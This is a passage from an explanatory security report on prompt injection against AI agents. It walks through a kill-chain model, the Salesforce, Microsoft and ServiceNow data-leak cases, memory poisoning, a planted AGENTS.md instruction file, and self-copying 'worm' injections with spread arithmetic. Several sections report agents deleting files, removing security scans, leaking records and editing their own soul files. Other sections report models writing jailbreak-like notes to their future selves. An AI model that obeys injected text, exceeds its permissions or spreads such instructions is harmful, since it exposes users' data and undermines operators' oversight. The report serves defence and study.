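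In August 2025, between Noma's report and the fix, Salesforce also began requiring a person to confirm certain actions before agents could take them, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and updating a customer's contact details (Salesforce, *Security Advisories*, 2025). Salesforce called these changes proactive and did not connect them with ForcedLeak.

None of these measures stops strangers from writing in a public form. According to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), Capsule Security disclosed new leaks through public forms in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio in April 2026, and both companies patched them.

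### The promptware kill chain

In conventional security, a kill chain is a model that divides an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to prompt injection. They use "promptware" for text, images or audio that make a language model carry out malicious activity, and they divide such attacks into seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | Defences they discuss |
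|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the context | Filters; separate handling of outside text |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or system prompt forbids | Training; agreement between several agents |
| Reconnaissance | The instructions make the model look for useful files and tools | None |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one session | Approval before saving to memory; regular resets |
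| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Filters on fetched text |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | Limits on tools at each step; detection of self-copying text |
| Actions on objective | The agent leaks data, spends money or runs harmful code | Isolation; fixed policies; user approval |

Few attacks use the whole chain. Brodt and colleagues classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, and none involved more than five stages. They assigned four stages to both EchoLeak and ForcedLeak: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence and actions on objective.

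The classification helps show where a defence would have mattered. Keeping strangers' emails out of Copilot's context would have stopped EchoLeak at initial access. Removing one expired domain would have stopped ForcedLeak at the last stage. A defence against lateral movement would not have helped in either case, because neither attack needed to spread.

Only two stages, initial access and actions on objective, appear in all 36 cases. Since nobody can guarantee keeping hostile text out, the final action is the most dependable place for a fixed rule. Brodt and colleagues recommend a broader strategy that "assumes initial access will occur" and tries to break the chain at every later stage, according to the summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026).

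Defences at different stages can still fail together. For example, the table lists user approval under both persistence and actions on objective, and a user who approves requests without understanding them could let an attacker through at both stages. A designer who counted these as two independent layers would overestimate the protection. Brodt and colleagues also found that every defence able to prevent an attack outright made the system significantly less useful, which may explain why companies often settle for layers that only reduce the odds of a successful attack.

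### How far the comparison with malware holds

Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection to malware in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay for the website Lawfare. They call the usual discussion of attacks and defences "dangerously myopic" because it concentrates on how instructions get in. Malware can also steal data, spy on users, spread and take remote commands, and researchers have demonstrated each of these with injected text. An organisation that only filters incoming text has no plan for when the filter fails.

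The resemblance is weaker at the stage called privilege escalation. In conventional attacks, the term means gaining permissions that the attacker's program lacked, such as an administrator's rights. Brodt and colleagues use it to mean getting a model to do something it can do but has been trained or told to refuse. Copilot already had the employee's permissions and gained no new ones during EchoLeak, so a security system that watches for changes in permissions would have had nothing to detect.

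Their definition of persistence is also broad. It includes an email or form entry that an agent might retrieve again, so the same message can count as both initial access and persistence. Their table shows four or more stages in 22 of the 36 cases, though their summary gives the number as "at least twenty-one". If a stored message did not count as a separate stage, five of those cases, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, would drop below four stages, leaving 17.

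Brodt and colleagues also argue that attacks have become more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025–2026. With so few cases, the rise from 58% to 71% between the last two periods could easily be chance. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent studies and incidents, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, who have reason to go further than earlier demonstrations did, so the figures are better evidence of what is possible than of what most attackers do.

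Remote control is still rare in this collection. Attackers kept directing an agent through prompts alone in only two cases, against ChatGPT in October 2024 and Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. The original title of Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026), released on January 14, described prompt injection as having evolved into "Multi-Step Malware". The February version changed this to "Multistep Malware Delivery Mechanism", which fits the evidence better.

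In several cases the injected text delivered ordinary malware. Researchers used injected text to make Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin run a program that kept control of the machine without further help from the model. Deleting the hostile text or repairing the agent would not remove the attacker, so the owner would have to clean the machine as after any other malware infection.

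## Can an injected instruction persist in files and spread to other agents?

An attacker can stay on a machine after the agent finishes its task by installing a program, or by getting the agent to save plain text that it or another agent will read later. An agent that can write files may therefore carry an injected instruction into later sessions and pass it to agents that never received the attacker's message.

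### How text outlasts a session

A model remembers nothing from one session to the next. When a session ends, the harness discards the context, including any injected text. Many products make up for this by saving notes to files and loading them again later, which gives an injection a way to persist:

1. While working on an ordinary task, the agent reads an outsider's text.
2. Following an instruction in that text, it saves something to a memory or instruction file.
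3. The session ends and the harness discards the context.
4. The user starts a new session, perhaps on an unrelated task, and the harness loads the file.

The text first arrived as tool output, which has no authority under OpenAI's Model Spec, but by the fourth step it appears to be part of the user's own set-up. Even a model that always followed the labels on its context could then follow the injected instruction, because the label is now wrong. Deleting the original email or web page would not remove the saved copy.

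How long an instruction lasts, and whom it reaches, depends on where the agent saves it:

| Where the text is saved | When it takes effect again |
|---|---|
| Instruction file in a project folder | Whenever an agent starts work in that folder |
| Long-term memory of an assistant | In the same user's later conversations |
| The agent's own settings | Whenever the agent starts, in any folder |
| Ordinary document or message | When somebody's agent happens to read it |

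Settings are a special case because they can make the harness start a program without involving the model. A more resistant model would therefore offer no protection once the settings have been changed. An ordinary document is the least reliable place to leave an instruction, but it can reach other people. LivePI's results for local files suggest that an agent may also trust a document more than an email.

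Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves*, argues that any saved text a later agent will read and trust is a security boundary. Its example is OpenAI models that injected instructions into their own summaries. OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks in one training run, and at least one of the bogus instructions changed later behaviour. A saved note can evidently redirect an agent no matter who wrote it, so a check on incoming email would miss some injections.

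### Poisoned memory

ChatGPT and some other assistants keep a long-term memory of what they learn about a user. Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in that memory.

Researchers at the security company Radware developed an attack on ChatGPT that they called ZombieAgent. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, it stole a user's private information and planted entries in the long-term memory ChatGPT keeps for that user. ChatGPT's servers sent the data out directly, so the user's machine showed no sign of a breach. ZombieAgent followed an earlier Radware attack on ChatGPT, ShadowLeak, after which OpenAI had added new protections.

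Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT, several of which involve memory. Some could expose the user's saved memories and chat history, and the list also includes persistence. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) listed poisoned memory among four ways research teams had broken AI agents within about ten days.

In the earlier route count, a memory that the agent can both read and write counts twice. It is a private store because it holds facts about the user, and it is also an untrusted source once an outsider has influenced it. Adding such a memory to the general assistant raises its number of routes from 120 to 168 (six sources × seven stores × four channels).

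Memory also means that an attacker who wants data from ten sessions may need to mislead the agent only once instead of in every session, though the model still has to follow the saved instruction each time. A low attack success rate for single messages is therefore less reassuring for an agent that keeps notes than for one that starts each session afresh.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

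Coding agents load saved instructions more openly than chat assistants do. A project's owner writes a text file that explains how to build and test the code, and an agent reads the file when it starts in that folder. Several coding agents share a format called AGENTS.md. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has accepted that format since September when it finds no file in its own format.

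Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, reports an attack that used such a file on a customer's computer. It crossed these boundaries:

1. A file from an unknown author reached the customer's Downloads folder.
2. Somebody started a coding agent in that folder, and the agent loaded the file as its instructions.
3. The agent tried to install a software package that security researchers already knew to be malicious.

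Forever Security's monitoring software stopped the installation before any code ran. David (2026) confirmed in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the malicious versions have since been removed from the public registry. That blocks this package but not the second step.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security demonstrated one possible route, in which a web page saved a similar file to the Downloads folder. The customer's case doesn't establish the claim in the report's subtitle that attackers drop these files from the web. In a test by the news site BleepingComputer, three common browsers downloaded the file without asking the user, though they displayed a notice, and a fourth asked first.

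#### What the tests add

The researchers ran the attacker's original file against Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers used the real malware once and a harmless substitute in most of the other tests.

The file also told Codex to change its own settings. Those settings apply to the whole machine, so the change would affect later sessions in any folder. It would persist even if the user noticed the strange file and deleted it.

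Forever Security tested Claude Code with a different file, designed to expose the user's login token. The attack succeeded in about half the tests. The company considers Claude harder to fool, but the two success rates are weak evidence for a ranking because the files and goals differed.

#### How exposed are other users?

Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. Its customers are companies, so a company may count even if only one employee does this. In the report's summary for managers, "half" is instead the share of companies whose employees use these assistants at all, which is less alarming. KIberblick points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for agents and produced the figures itself.

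According to the same summary, the attack needs no mistake by the user. It does need someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder. People have ordinary reasons to do that, such as tidying the folder or working on a new download, and may not think of it as a risk.

Forever Security sees nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to fix, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That is true of current products, but vendors could change the design. A harness could refuse to load instruction files from a folder that websites can write to, or ask the user before using one for the first time. Perplexity made a comparable change when it barred Comet's agent from local files. Until vendors do something similar, David advises people to start agents only in folders they control and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run.

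### Text that copies itself

An instruction in one person's memory file affects only that person. If the instruction also gets the agent to copy it to places other agents read, the attack can spread without further work by the attacker. Security researchers call this a worm, after the self-copying programs that have spread between computers since the 1980s.

The best-known early example with language models is Morris II, named after the Morris worm of 1988. Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton presented it in March 2024, according to *Prompt Worms*, an article on the developer site DEV Community. The worm was a prompt that made a model produce another malicious prompt in its answer, according to IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. The researchers tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaVA, an open-source model. It could extract personal data from email,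 among other things.

Later work distinguishes two ways injected text can spread. In some early attacks, software copied the text, because a shared memory stored every incoming message word for word and later supplied it to other requests. In others, the text spreads only if the model writes it again, so training can do more to prevent this second kind.

In July 2026, Håkon Måløy described an attack on Copilot for Word, which Willison (2026) relates in *AI Worming through Word*. An attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as source material. Copilot may follow the instructions while drafting, and may also copy them into the new document. That document can then affect the next one, even if the attacker's original is no longer there. A person still has to choose each document as a source, so the attack spreads more slowly than a traditional worm. But people often reuse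 old reports and templates, and they tend to trust documents written by colleagues.

### OpenAI's finding of September 2026

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. According to *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026), it was one of nine reports on a new OpenAI website about models that had behaved in unintended ways.

The injections came out of the automated attacks that OpenAI uses to train its models. OpenAI gave the attacking model an extra goal: the injection had to make its target repeat the injection somewhere that others could read it. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), which quotes the post at length, reports which models took part:

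| Where the text was copied | Model that found the attack | Model that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A GPT-Red-style attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini | A model based on GPT-5.4-mini |
| Files | A GPT-Red-style attacker based on GPT-5.4-mini | A model based on GPT-5.4-mini |
| Slack messages | GPT-5.5, running in Codex | GPT-5.5 |

The models in the first two rows were internal research versions. 杨 describes the affected models as relatively weak, a description that fits those rows better than the third.

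In the email case, a user asked the agent to reply to a message and arrange an appointment. Instructions in the message made the agent change the language of its reply and include the whole original message, so the reply carried the instructions too. The effect was harmless, and quoting an earlier email is so common that a user might not notice anything odd.

Other cases did more damage within the simulation. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that a false system warning led one agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A second agent removed a security scan from a software build script. In the Slack case, a series of messages drew the agent away from its task until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection.

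All of this happened in training and evaluation, with simulated tools. OpenAI knows of no real incident of this kind and published the finding because the type of attack was new. Cross notes that each example shows only one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents. It is harder to tell whether a second agent would copy the text again, as it would have to for the instruction to count as a worm.

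Spread in the email example is also limited because a reply normally goes back to the sender, so it reaches nobody new unless other people are on the thread. A single copy in a shared file or busy chat channel can reach many more agents.

OpenAI was looking for injections that copy themselves, so finding them is good evidence that such text exists for these models, but does not show how often an attacker would find one or how often it would work. OpenAI first saw the behaviour on June 27, while training GPT-5.6, and has made self-copying one of the goals in its attacks on future models. It expects those models to resist better.

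### Mind Viruses: measuring a chain of agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) tested the step that OpenAI's examples leave out. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. The researchers, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic, infected the first agent themselves by changing its standing instructions, so the study measures what happens after an attack has succeeded once.

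The researchers developed the texts by a simple form of artificial evolution. A language model wrote many versions, the researchers tested how well each one spread, and the model then wrote variations on those that spread best.

#### A team with a shared project

In the first experiment, six agents worked on one software project. They shared files and could message each other, and each kept a memory file. One agent, which could only send messages, tried to interest the others in an ideology. Two of the ideologies were mostly benign, such as concern for whales, and two were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people. At the end, a language model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only if the file clearly promoted the ideology.

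Benign ideas spread in every model family the researchers tested, although DeepSeek V3.2 failed to record one of these ideas in its memory. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B also adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not.

Infected agents sometimes dropped the project altogether. In 20 trials with Gemini 3 Flash and the idea of AI supremacy, agents often left files meant to preserve the idea, but they went on to probe the cloud machine they were running on in only one trial. The ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to pass the message to the rest. Much of the spread in the fully connected team thus came from a single persistent sender.

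#### A chain of strangers

The second experiment removed that advantage. Two agents met, exchanged messages for a limited number of turns and then lost their context, keeping only what they had saved in files. An infected agent then met a fresh one, and so on for up to ten meetings in a row.

The researchers modelled these agents on OpenClaw. Each had an empty memory file and a "soul" file, which describes the agent's character and goals. The agent can edit its soul file, which the harness loads into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before anything else.

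Here the researchers also tested instructions to carry out one of four actions, which ranged from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting the user's files or running an unknown installation script. They counted an agent as infected if it carried out the action and saved the instruction to pass it on.

The rate of infection fell slightly at the second meeting and then remained nearly constant. It depended heavily on where the previous agent had saved the text:

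| Carrier | Share of later carriers | Infected the next agent | Carrier failed to pass it on | Next agent did not accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Text saved in the soul file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Text saved in another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that had saved the text in an ordinary file mostly failed to pass it on because they missed or ignored it when a new session began. When they did pass it on, it worked more than half the time. The soul file was more effective because it put the instruction in the model's context at the start of every session, much as the planted file in the Downloads folder did for Codex.

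Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that an infection will tend to grow if each carrier meets more than 1/*p* other agents, where *p* is the chance of infection at each meeting. That means two meetings are enough at 55%, compared with six at 17%. Injected text would therefore spread much less easily if a product prevented agents from editing the file it loads into their system prompt, even if the agents followed injected instructions just as readily.

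#### Which models resisted

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action instructions as well. Even the first agent, which started with the text in its soul file, removed it and warned the agent it met. The researchers tried to evolve a harmless version against Sonnet 4.6 and failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its soul file was empty.

GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy, was roughly as susceptible to the action instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5. The evolved texts presented each action as useful, such as routine housekeeping on a shared machine. A model that rejects an openly harmful ideology may still accept a harmful action that looks like maintenance. The goal of stealing secrets never spread among Haiku agents despite several attempts, but it did spread to some extent among Gemini 3 Flash agents.

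The comparison is somewhat unfair to Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because the researchers developed most of their attack texts against those two models, while the others faced attacks designed for different models. Sonnet 4.6's result is stronger than most because the researchers also attacked it directly.

#### The one-paragraph warning

The most effective defence also took the least effort. The researchers added one paragraph to the target's soul file, warning it about ideas that promote their own spread. Infection almost disappeared, and it did not return when the researchers evolved new texts against agents with the warning. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean its soul file.

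This is an unusually good result for a defence made only of words, but the test was limited. The evolved texts openly told agents to pass on a protocol, which is the kind of instruction the warning describes. OpenAI's email example only asked for a reply that quoted the original message, and an agent might not connect that request with a warning about contagious ideas. The researchers also used a basic search method and did not include the strongest known attacks. The warning is about self-copying text, so it offers no obvious protection against an injection that only makes an agent steal a file.

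Agents passed the text on less often when they had a task to do, mainly because they lost track of it while working. By default, messages from the other agent arrived through the user's prompt, as group-chat messages did in LivePI. Agents became more suspicious when the researchers told them they were on a social network.

In the researchers' small copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their method produced no text that spread through posts alone. Unrelated posts diluted the message. They got moderate spread with Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional program that overwrote the soul file. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts, but none spread very successfully.

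Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the present risk is real but limited. An attacker who has compromised one agent on a shared machine usually already controls the machine, and on an open social network, posting the same message a thousand times is easier than making it spread by itself. Self-copying text becomes useful when an attacker can reach the valuable agent only through other agents, as may happen inside a company.

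### The threshold for spread

Whether copying leads to an outbreak depends on how many new copies each copy produces:

new copies per copy = readers × chance of copying

Whether an injected instruction keeps spreading depends on the number of agents that read each copy, multiplied by the probability that one of them makes another copy that as many agents will read. If the product is below one, each round is on average smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The outbreak can grow if the product is above one.

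Suppose that 30 agents read each copy and each has a 2% chance of copying it. That gives 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 new copies per copy. One affected agent leads on average to 0.6 more, those lead to 0.36, and the total is:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 affected agents

If each reader has a 5% chance of copying the text, each affected agent spreads it to an average of 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 others. Each round is then larger on average than the last, and the average total after ten rounds is about 171 agents. However, there is a 21% chance that none of the first 30 readers copies the text, and about a 40% chance that the outbreak dies out at some point through luck alone.

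| Readers per copy | Chance of copying | New copies per copy | Affected agents on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 5% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 30 | 5% | 1.5 | Can keep growing |

Private replies spread an instruction poorly because each copy has only one reader, so the result in the first row cannot exceed one, however persuasive the text is. A figure just under the threshold leaves little margin, since in the fourth row a rise from 2% to 3% makes the average outbreak four times as large.

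The formula assumes that each copy reaches new agents, but members of a small team mostly read each other's documents, so an outbreak there soon runs out of new agents to reach. It also assumes that copies stay equally contagious. In the Mind Viruses experiments, ideologies that agents retold in their own words often became milder, while exact copies kept their content. The 55% measured there is not a reliable estimate for a company's agents, because most of the test agents had nothing else to do and met a stranger who was eager to talk.

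#### What containment has to achieve

Defenders have to keep the number of new copies per copy below one, preferably well below, but they do not have to prevent every copy. With 30 readers, each reader's chance of copying the text has to stay under 3.3%. If training and warnings cannot get that chance below 5%, each copy has to reach fewer than 20 agents. If half of the 30 readers used a model that never copies such text, the example's 1.5 new copies per copy would fall to 0.75.

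The rates at which an injected instruction spreads through different applications add up. If each compromised agent produces an average of 0.6 new copies through shared documents and another 0.6 through chat, neither route would sustain an outbreak alone, but the total of 1.2 can. A security team that tested the two applications separately would pass both. System-wide access adds to this risk because the instruction can spread through every application in which the agent can write.

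Persistence also affects spread, because agents can keep reading a saved copy until it is deleted. Suppose three new agents a day read a document containing an injected instruction, and each has a 5% chance of copying the instruction. After ten days, 30 agents have read it and made an average of 1.5 copies in total. If someone removes the document after six days, 18 agents have read it and made an average of 0.9 copies. Finding and deleting copies quickly can therefore do as much to limit the spread as making the agents more resistant.

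Requiring a person's approval can reduce the number of readers an injected instruction reaches. Cross recommends it for messages to many recipients and for changes to shared code, which expose the most readers to a single copy. Approving every reply would take far more time and reduce the spread very little.

Staying below the threshold limits how far the text spreads from each starting point, but does not limit how many starting points there are. If each copy produces 0.6 new copies, an attacker who plants the text with 1,000 agents would still affect about 2,500 on average, including the original 1,000. Containment does not prevent those first 1,000 successes, which come from ordinary prompt injection.

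Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once many agents carry the injected text, operators have to reset most of them at about the same time, or the remaining carriers will reinfect the clean ones. If each copy produced 1.5 new copies per round, an outbreak cut in half would return to its former size in less than two rounds.

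## How does the risk grow from one product to a whole organisation?

Someone who runs one agent at home can usually find out who writes to it, what it can open and what it did yesterday. In a company, that knowledge is split among several people. The marketing team publishes a web form, an administrator sets an agent's permissions, a salesperson asks the agent a question, and a security analyst sees a log entry. An outsider's text can get past all four people while each does their normal work.

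### What an organisation adds

Companies need to hear from strangers through contact forms, support tickets and shared mailboxes. Their software stores these messages beside internal records, and agents read both. For example, according to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making company agents, by default take in text from web chat, Teams, email inboxes, forms in SharePoint (Microsoft's service for sharing company files) and a programming interface. Visitors can use the web chat without logging in.

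Shared drives increase the number of possible attackers. A contractor, a junior colleague or anyone who steals their passwords can write files that agents with much wider access will read. One document on a shared drive can also reach hundreds of agents without copying itself.

Many company agents work through a service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose 500 salespeople can each open 200 customer records, with no overlap. If an agent has only the permissions of the employee using it, one successful injection can expose at most 200 records. A service account that serves all 500 people needs access to all 100,000 records, so one injection may expose them all. The attacker also doesn't need to target an employee who can open the records they want, because any employee's question can trigger the attack.

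### From a public form to customer records

On September 24, 2026, Zenity Labs published an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that it named SalesBleed. It started with the same public Web-to-Lead forms as ForcedLeak a year earlier. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes a chain that crossed four boundaries:

1. An outsider with no Salesforce login filled in a company's form, and Salesforce stored the entry as a sales lead.
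2. An agent processed the lead in the normal course of business and treated text in the record as instructions.
3. The agent used its query tool to collect data such as company names and the size of deals.
4. The data left by a route that Salesforce's control on trusted addresses failed to stop.

No employee had to click anything. Zenity's researchers requested only names and deal sizes, but they point out that an attacker could have used the injection to request anything the query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes customers' accounts and contacts. The form was equally easy to fill in however much data the agent could reach, so the agent's permissions determined how much a company could lose.

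The attack could also target the company's own staff. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports that an attacker could use Agentforce to post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. Phishing messages try to trick people into giving up passwords or other secrets. Employees have more reason to trust a post from their company's agent than an email from a stranger. The attacker could then use a stolen password to get into systems that the agent could not reach.

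Zenity reported the weaknesses in June, and on August 18 Salesforce finished closing the gap in the address control it had added in response to ForcedLeak. In April 2026, between ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, Capsule Security had disclosed another leak through Agentforce's lead forms. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce fixed that specific scenario and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions.

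All three repairs acted near the end of the attack. Salesforce can hardly keep malicious text out of its lead forms, since they exist to collect text from strangers. As long as the agent that reads new leads can also query the rest of the database, any new way to send data out makes the form dangerous again.

#### The same flaw at Microsoft

Capsule Security found a similar weakness in Copilot Studio. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) covers both findings. In Microsoft's case, the outsider's text came in through a SharePoint form and overrode the agent's instructions. Adversa AI adds that the agent then sent data out through an email action its builder had connected.

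Capsule reported the flaw on November 24, 2025, and Microsoft patched it 52 days later, on January 15, 2026. The flaw is tracked as CVE-2026-21520 and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Claw Times also reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaking, but this claim needs confirmation. Adversa AI describes a different failure, in which defences detected the leak but did not block it, and this could have occurred before the patch.

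Microsoft and Salesforce wrote their platforms separately, so two such similar leaks are more likely to come from the shared design than from a shared coding error. Zenity's researchers, writing about SalesBleed, likewise expect the risk in any agent that reads outsiders' records, displays links or images to users, and has tools that reach sensitive data.

### From one project to a reviewer's permissions

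An attacker who works in or with an organisation may already have an account with few rights. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, for example, an agent can let that person act with a colleague's rights. Developers propose a code change by opening a pull request, which a colleague reviews before accepting. Microsoft supplies an MCP connector that lets an agent read pull requests and work elsewhere on the platform.

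On July 21, 2026, Manifold Security published a weakness in this arrangement. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security vendor Secure.com, reports the demonstration, which in outline crossed these boundaries:

1. A contributor with access to one project put instructions in the text of a pull request.
2. A reviewer with access to several projects asked a coding agent to review it, and the connector passed the text to the agent.
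3. The agent used the reviewer's rights to read confidential material in a project closed to the contributor.
4. The agent put that material where the contributor could read it.

The reviewer's login was valid throughout. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, likewise attributes the exposure to the developer's permissions. The data stayed on the company's own platform, so a rule against sending data to outside addresses would not have blocked anything. Within an organisation, data can leak through any place that someone with fewer rights can read.

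Code review makes this kind of attack more likely to reach a valuable target. Reviewers are usually more senior than contributors and have access to more projects, so text routinely passes from people with fewer access rights to people with more. The same is true of expense claims and technical support requests. The attacker doesn't have to work out who has useful access, because the text goes to that person as part of the normal process.

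Manifold got the same result with two coding agents, Copilot CLI and Claude Code, so a company could not rely on switching between them for protection. Microsoft had already added Spotlighting to the connector, but Spotlighting marked only some of the content the connector returned.

Unlike the form-based leaks, this weakness was still open when the reports appeared. Microsoft had acknowledged it but had not released a fix by July 22. Companies should assume it remains open unless Microsoft has confirmed a fix. Secure.com warns that the exposure grows as teams automate their reviews, because the agent then runs whenever a pull request arrives, without anyone asking it to, and often nobody reads the result.

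### From one agent to another

Companies often divide work among specialised agents. One might sort incoming tickets, another look up records and a third send messages. Dividing the tools this way appears to satisfy Willison's test for the lethal trifecta, as the route count from the single-product case shows:

| Agent | Sources | Stores | Channels | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket sorter | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
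| Records agent | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both, if the sorter can delegate | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

Neither agent has a route for a leak when a reviewer examines it alone. Once the sorter can call the records agent, text from any of the sorter's three sources can influence what the records agent does, and the pair has 24 routes for a leak. A list of an agent's tools therefore understates its reach unless it includes the tools of every agent it can call.

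In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated this problem in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI agent platform. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as IT requests. A user with few rights put instructions in a record. When a user with greater rights later asked an agent to do a harmless job on that record, the agent followed the instructions by recruiting a more powerful agent. The second agent could read and change other records and email their contents out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on at the time.

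The recruited agent had more powerful tools, and by default Now Assist agents ran with the permissions of the person who had started the first agent, not those of whoever had written the text. The attack therefore let the attacker use a second agent's tools with another person's permissions, without having access to either.

Costello attributed the result to default settings that put agents on the same team and let them discover one another. ServiceNow responded that the system was working as intended and clarified its documentation, so the problem was disclosed but not fixed in the way SalesBleed was. Protection depends on each customer separating agents into smaller teams and requiring supervision for the powerful ones. ServiceNow's position resembles Anthropic's on Claude Desktop Extensions, except that ServiceNow's default settings, rather than the customer, created the combination.

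A ticket sorter that can't delegate tasks to other agents leaves more work for people, and the company bought the agents to reduce that work. But connecting agents also creates paths that make lateral movement easier for a future attacker.

### What the records show

An injected agent may leave none of the signs that conventional break-ins often do, such as failed logins, denied requests or a connection from an unfamiliar machine. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the account had permission for every action, so an ordinary activity log would show a reviewer opening pages and posting text. An investigator who found the leak might first suspect the reviewer. If the agent used a shared service account, the log might not even show whose conversation had led to the action.

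The order of the actions can still reveal the attack. Secure.com recommends looking for activity in other projects while an agent is reviewing a pull request in one. This works only if the log links each tool call to the task the user set. In September 2026, Microsoft added audit log events for AI code reviews (Hellem, 2026, *Updates to Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos*). Such events can help an investigator establish that an AI was involved, but finding the text that misled it requires a record of what it had read.

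The volume of activity also makes attacks harder to detect. If 1,000 agents each make 200 tool calls a day, the log gains 200,000 entries daily. A rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of them produces 200 false alarms a day, while an attack that takes five calls adds at most five real ones. Rules that flag fewer calls reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. Agents with narrow jobs are easier to monitor because an analyst can specify in advance what, for example, a ticket sorter should never do. This is harder for a general assistant with access to everything, because almost any sequence of calls could be a legitimate request.

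### One message, a thousand agents

Suppose a message on a company-wide channel reaches 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it. The expected number that obey is:

1,000 × 0.005 = 5

If the outcomes are independent, the formula for repeated attempts applies, with agents in place of attempts:

chance that at least one obeys = 1 − 0.995^1,000 ≈ 99.3%

A rate that looks excellent for one agent therefore makes at least one failure nearly certain for the company. If the agents fail independently, the number of failures falls between one and ten about 98% of the time, and the chance of 50 failures is negligible.

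The attack's results probably aren't independent across agents, because the agents may all be copies of one model with the same system prompt and filters, reading the same message. If the message exploits a weakness in that model, it may work on nearly all of them; otherwise it will fail on nearly all. In the extreme case, a 0.5% success rate means that 0.5% of messages work on every agent and the rest work on none.

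The expected number is five in every row below, but the risks are very different:

| How the agents' responses are related | Chance that at least one obeys | Average number that obey, if any do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99.3% | 5 |
| Ten groups of 100, identical within each group | 4.9% | 102 |
| 1% of messages work on about half the agents, the rest on none | 1% | 500 |
| All identical | 0.5% | 1,000 |

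A standard test can't distinguish these four situations. If a laboratory tries 1,000 different messages once each, it should expect five successes in each situation. It has to replay the successful messages to find out whether they work again. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, such replays often worked, which is closer to the third row than to the first.

Copies do differ in practice. Models usually choose each word with some randomness, so the same agent can respond differently to the same text. Employees also ask different questions and give their agents different files and connectors. Differences in the surrounding software matter too, as Nguyen and colleagues' replays showed. A company that gives everybody the same agent with the same settings removes much of this variation, and a shared task, such as summarising the morning's announcements, removes more.

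Using several models helps a company only if its agents' access is also separate. If each agent can reach only its own user's files, the damage grows with the number of agents that follow the injected instructions, and mixing models limits the worst case. If every agent can reach the same customer database, one failure may be enough to lose it. Moving from one fleet of identical agents to ten independent groups would then raise the chance of that loss from 0.5% to 4.9%.

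An attacker can improve all these odds by practising beforehand or by sending many different messages, as they can against a single agent. In the last row, however, a message that works on one agent works on the whole fleet.

### How much does central management help?

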